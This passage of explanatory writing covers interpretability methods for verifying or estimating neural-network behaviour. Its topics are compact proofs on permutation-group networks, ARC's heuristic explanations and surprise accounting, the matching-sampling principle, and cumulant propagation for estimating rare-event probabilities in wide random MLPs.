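Compact proofs can also help settle disputes between explanations. There are 120 ways to rearrange five objects, and performing two rearrangements in a row has the same effect as a single one. Two research teams studied small networks trained to predict that single rearrangement and reached different conclusions about the mechanism. In one account, each neuron responds equally to every rearrangement within a block, such as all those that move the first object to third place.

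Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, turned the block explanation into a program and ran it on 100 networks. The lower bound it proved on accuracy was 0% for every network. The observation about blocks is correct, but it leaves many of the weights undetermined, so the proof has to assume worst-case values for them.

In their own explanation, the neurons also work with a small set of points, such as five evenly spaced points on a sphere in four dimensions. Each rearrangement permutes these points. In an idealised network that works this way, the scores depend only on how a proposed answer differs from the correct one, so a single run is enough to check whether the network is right on all 14,400 pairs of rearrangements. The program then bounds how far the real network's scores can be from the ideal ones.

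This gave a guarantee of at least 95% for 45 of the 100 networks, in an average of 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.2 seconds for checking every pair. The saving would grow with the number of rearrangements. The guarantee was 0% for about half of the networks. Many of these worked differently from the explanation; for example, some lacked neurons for certain pairs of points.

A tight bound is strong evidence for an explanation, but Wu and colleagues caution that a failed bound is weak evidence against one, because the program may have been more pessimistic than necessary. The original tests of the block explanation altered the network's activations. When Wu and colleagues repeated those tests on a network for which the block explanation cannot hold, the results pointed in the same direction as the original results.

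In 2025, Gross told Filan that the next step was to explain language models using crosscoders, which are sparse autoencoders trained on the activations of all layers together. The plan was to calculate how accurate the model would be if the crosscoder were exact, and then bound the errors feature by feature instead of text by text. Gross expected the final bounds to be vacuous in almost all cases, but a large individual error term could still reveal features that interact in a way the crosscoder misses.

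### Assuming independence by default

ARC funded the work on finding the largest of four numbers but considers proof unworkable as a long-term goal for large networks. In its 2024 response, ARC argues that proof is too strict because it has to cover every way a network's parts might interact, including ways irrelevant to the network's behaviour. Even mathematicians often cannot prove that something lacks structure. About one in ten of the decimal digits of π seem to be zeros, as we would expect if the digits were random, but nobody has proved that this proportion holds indefinitely.

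ARC proposes to treat quantities as independent by default and to revise the estimate when someone points out a relevant pattern. ARC calls the list of patterns, together with the estimate they lead to, a heuristic explanation. This is a formal object, written in a mathematical language, from which an algorithm can calculate a number, and it is different from heuristic explanation methods such as SHAP. It may be as long as the network itself and as hard for a person to read.

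For the transformers that find the largest of four numbers, ARC's estimates follow roughly the same steps as the cubic proof but approximate the error terms instead of bounding them. The estimates came much closer to the true accuracy than the proved bounds did, but unlike those bounds, they are not guaranteed to stay at or below it.

### Surprise accounting

Surprise accounting measures how good such an explanation is. The surprise of an event with probability p is log₂(1/p) bits, so a fair coin landing heads is worth one bit. The total is

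total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

The first term counts the choices in the explanation that happened to fit, and the second measures how unlikely the behaviour still seems. A longer explanation is better only if it reduces the second term by more than it adds to the first, much as in a compression bound.

ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs. Its top and bottom halves use the same inputs, and a final gate combines their results. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for every combination of inputs.

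1. Without an explanation, each of the 2⁸ = 256 outputs could have been TRUE or FALSE. The total surprise is 256 bits.
2. The final gate is an OR, which outputs TRUE for three-quarters of random inputs. Pointing this out costs 1 bit, and 256 × log₂(1/0.75) ≈ 106 bits remain, for a total of about 107.
3. The NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern, so the halves tend to disagree. This raises the probability of TRUE from 0.75 to about 0.78. The pattern costs another 15 bits and saves slightly more than that, so the total is still about 107.
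4. Wherever the top half has an AND, the bottom half has an OR, and vice versa. This costs 7 more bits, but it means that the bottom half always outputs the opposite of the top half. One of the two is therefore always TRUE, no surprise remains, and the total is 23 bits.

The last explanation is also a proof, while the 107-bit ones are only estimates. ARC built the circuit by choosing the top half at random and copying its negation into the bottom half, so the circuit should have no further structure.

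A reader objected that the example starts from a known fact, whereas in practice nobody knows whether a model will ever do something dangerous. ARC replied that one could start from a weaker claim that sampling supports, such as a failure rate below one in a million, and look for the best explanation of that. In the circuit, the best explanation for "TRUE on at least 99% of inputs" is probably the same 23-bit explanation, which shows that the output is TRUE on all inputs.

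### The matching-sampling principle

ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) replaced this general programme with the more concrete goal of estimating a network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling can in the same time. The estimate has to be mechanistic, meaning it follows from the network's structure. The term has no formal definition, but an example helps. Suppose a network outputs 1 on a hundred random inputs. With sampling, we would conclude that it probably outputs 1 nearly everywhere, whereas a mechanistic estimate can use those results only for the hundred inputs themselves, unless we have found a reason why the others should be similar.

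Knowing a model's structure can greatly reduce the sampling needed to estimate the probability of a rare event. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Its probability is then 10⁻¹⁸, so detecting it by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs, while estimating each condition's probability separately would take about three million. But if the conditions always occur together and the estimate wrongly treats them as independent, the true probability is one in a million, a trillion times the estimate.

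The matching-sampling principle is ARC's conjecture that mechanistic estimates can always keep up with sampling. Let M be a network with weights θ, and split its input into a context c and a remaining part x, both random. For every architecture there should be an estimator G, and for every θ an explanation π not much longer than θ, such that G takes about as long as 1/ε² runs of the network and satisfies

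E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² E_c[Var_x M(c, x)]

The left-hand side is the squared error averaged over contexts, and the right-hand side is the error from sampling 1/ε² inputs. The principle includes contexts because an explanation could otherwise simply contain the answer.

An explanation is useful only if someone can find it, so the principle has a second version, in which a procedure running alongside training can build the explanation in about the same time as training takes. ARC thinks avoiding a catastrophe easily justifies doubling the cost of training.

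For an auditor, the main weakness is that G doesn't check the explanation it receives. ARC considers this acceptable because a solution to the second version would give accurate estimates on average over the randomness of training, without any check. It adds that if training happens to select weights with an unusual average output, the explanation can include this fact but not a short proof of it. But a bank with something to hide could supply a false explanation to get a reassuring estimate, whereas a false explanation can't raise the bound in a compact proof. If G had to check π, it would need far more time, by a factor of up to the length of θ.

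### Wide random networks

The main result so far concerns multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are plain networks built from a chain of weight tables and ReLUs. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies how to estimate the average output of one particular network with random weights, over normally distributed inputs, without running it.

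Cumulant propagation follows the distribution of activations through the layers. Cumulants are numbers that summarise a distribution. The first-order ones are the means, the second-order ones are the variances and covariances, and the higher-order ones measure departures from a normal distribution. The method can calculate exactly how a weight table changes the cumulants, but for a ReLU it uses an approximation based on the cumulants it has kept. For example, if the ReLU's input is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, its average output is 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399. The formula gives this directly, while an average over 100 random inputs would typically be off by about 0.06.

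With cumulants up to order K, the squared error falls in proportion to 1/nᴷ as the width n grows. Wu and colleagues proved that the best version of the method reaches a squared error of order ε² in time n/ε², compared with n²/ε² for sampling, so it is faster by a factor of n, up to a constant. The proof assumes a fixed number of layers, polynomial activation functions (which excludes ReLU), and a squared error of order 1/n² or less. The experiments used ReLU networks and tested how much of the speedup appears at width 256.

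| Hidden layers | Comparison with sampling at equal accuracy |
|---|---|
| 2 | About 1,000 times fewer operations |
| 4 | About 10 to 100 times fewer, and in some cases over 100 |
| 8 | More operations than sampling once K reaches 4 |

These figures count arithmetic operations. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* notes that the current software often takes longer to run than sampling, because nobody has seriously optimised it. The theory predicts that the method would again outperform sampling at eight layers if the networks were wide enough. Nobody yet knows whether any mechanistic method can match sampling for very deep or narrow random networks.

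The results for rare events, which random tests easily miss, are more relevant to safety. Wu and colleagues changed the last layer of their four-layer networks so that the average output was the probability of a rare event. Using about as many operations as it takes to run 5,695 random samples, their method estimated probabilities around one in 570,000 with a relative error below 30%. It still did better than the alternatives for probabilities almost 100 times smaller.

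They also used the estimates to train a small network to imitate a larger one, without running either on any inputs. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. The eventual aim is to train models to avoid rare disasters that might never appear in a training sample.

The theorem bounds the squared error averaged over random weights, so it does not guarantee that the estimate is accurate for a particular network. By Markov's inequality, at most 1% of random networks can have an error more than ten times the root-mean-square error, but the estimate does not show whether a given network is one of them. There is no such theorem for trained networks.

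ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* applies the same approach to other random problems. It includes methods for estimating how many solutions a random logical formula has, and how likely a random point is to lie on the chosen side of many random planes. These methods roughly match or beat sampling, but a method for the permanent, a quantity calculated from a table of numbers, still does worse.

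### Doubts about trained networks

Cumulant propagation works on random networks because their activations are nearly normal and the low-order cumulants capture most of what affects the estimate. Training can make some high-order cumulants important, and there are far too many to track. ARC compares its result on random networks to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step would be an algorithm that updates the explanation after each training step to identify which high-order cumulants the estimator should track. By 2025, ARC had made partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the final weights were trained.

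The method also needs a formula for the distribution of inputs. This requirement is reasonable for board games or simulated physics, but a bank, for example, has only records of past applicants.

Critics doubt that suitable explanations of trained models exist or that anyone could find them. Their main objection is that some behaviour has no explanation inside the network. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because of events in the world, so an explanation has to include this as a plain fact about the data. But then it might also include "the model behaves well whenever someone asks it to" as a plain fact, even though that is the behaviour that needs explaining. Critics also worry that searching for the best explanation could waste effort. It might involve deriving a theory of gravity for a model that has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without learning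 any theory that connects them.

ARC's researchers now want to explain everything the network computes and to accept unexplained facts, preferably simple ones, only about the data. The fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" takes few parameters to store, while a rule that the model always behaves well is about as complicated as the model itself. The researchers also no longer expect the search to determine which details are worth explaining, because the estimator can handle unstructured details by computing for longer.

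These answers are clearer, but nobody has yet shown that the plan they describe works on a realistic trained model. ARC's researchers concede that any realistic use will have to deal with facts learned from data. They are working first on networks in fully specified settings, such as a Python interpreter, and expect that if the approach fails, it will probably fail there too.
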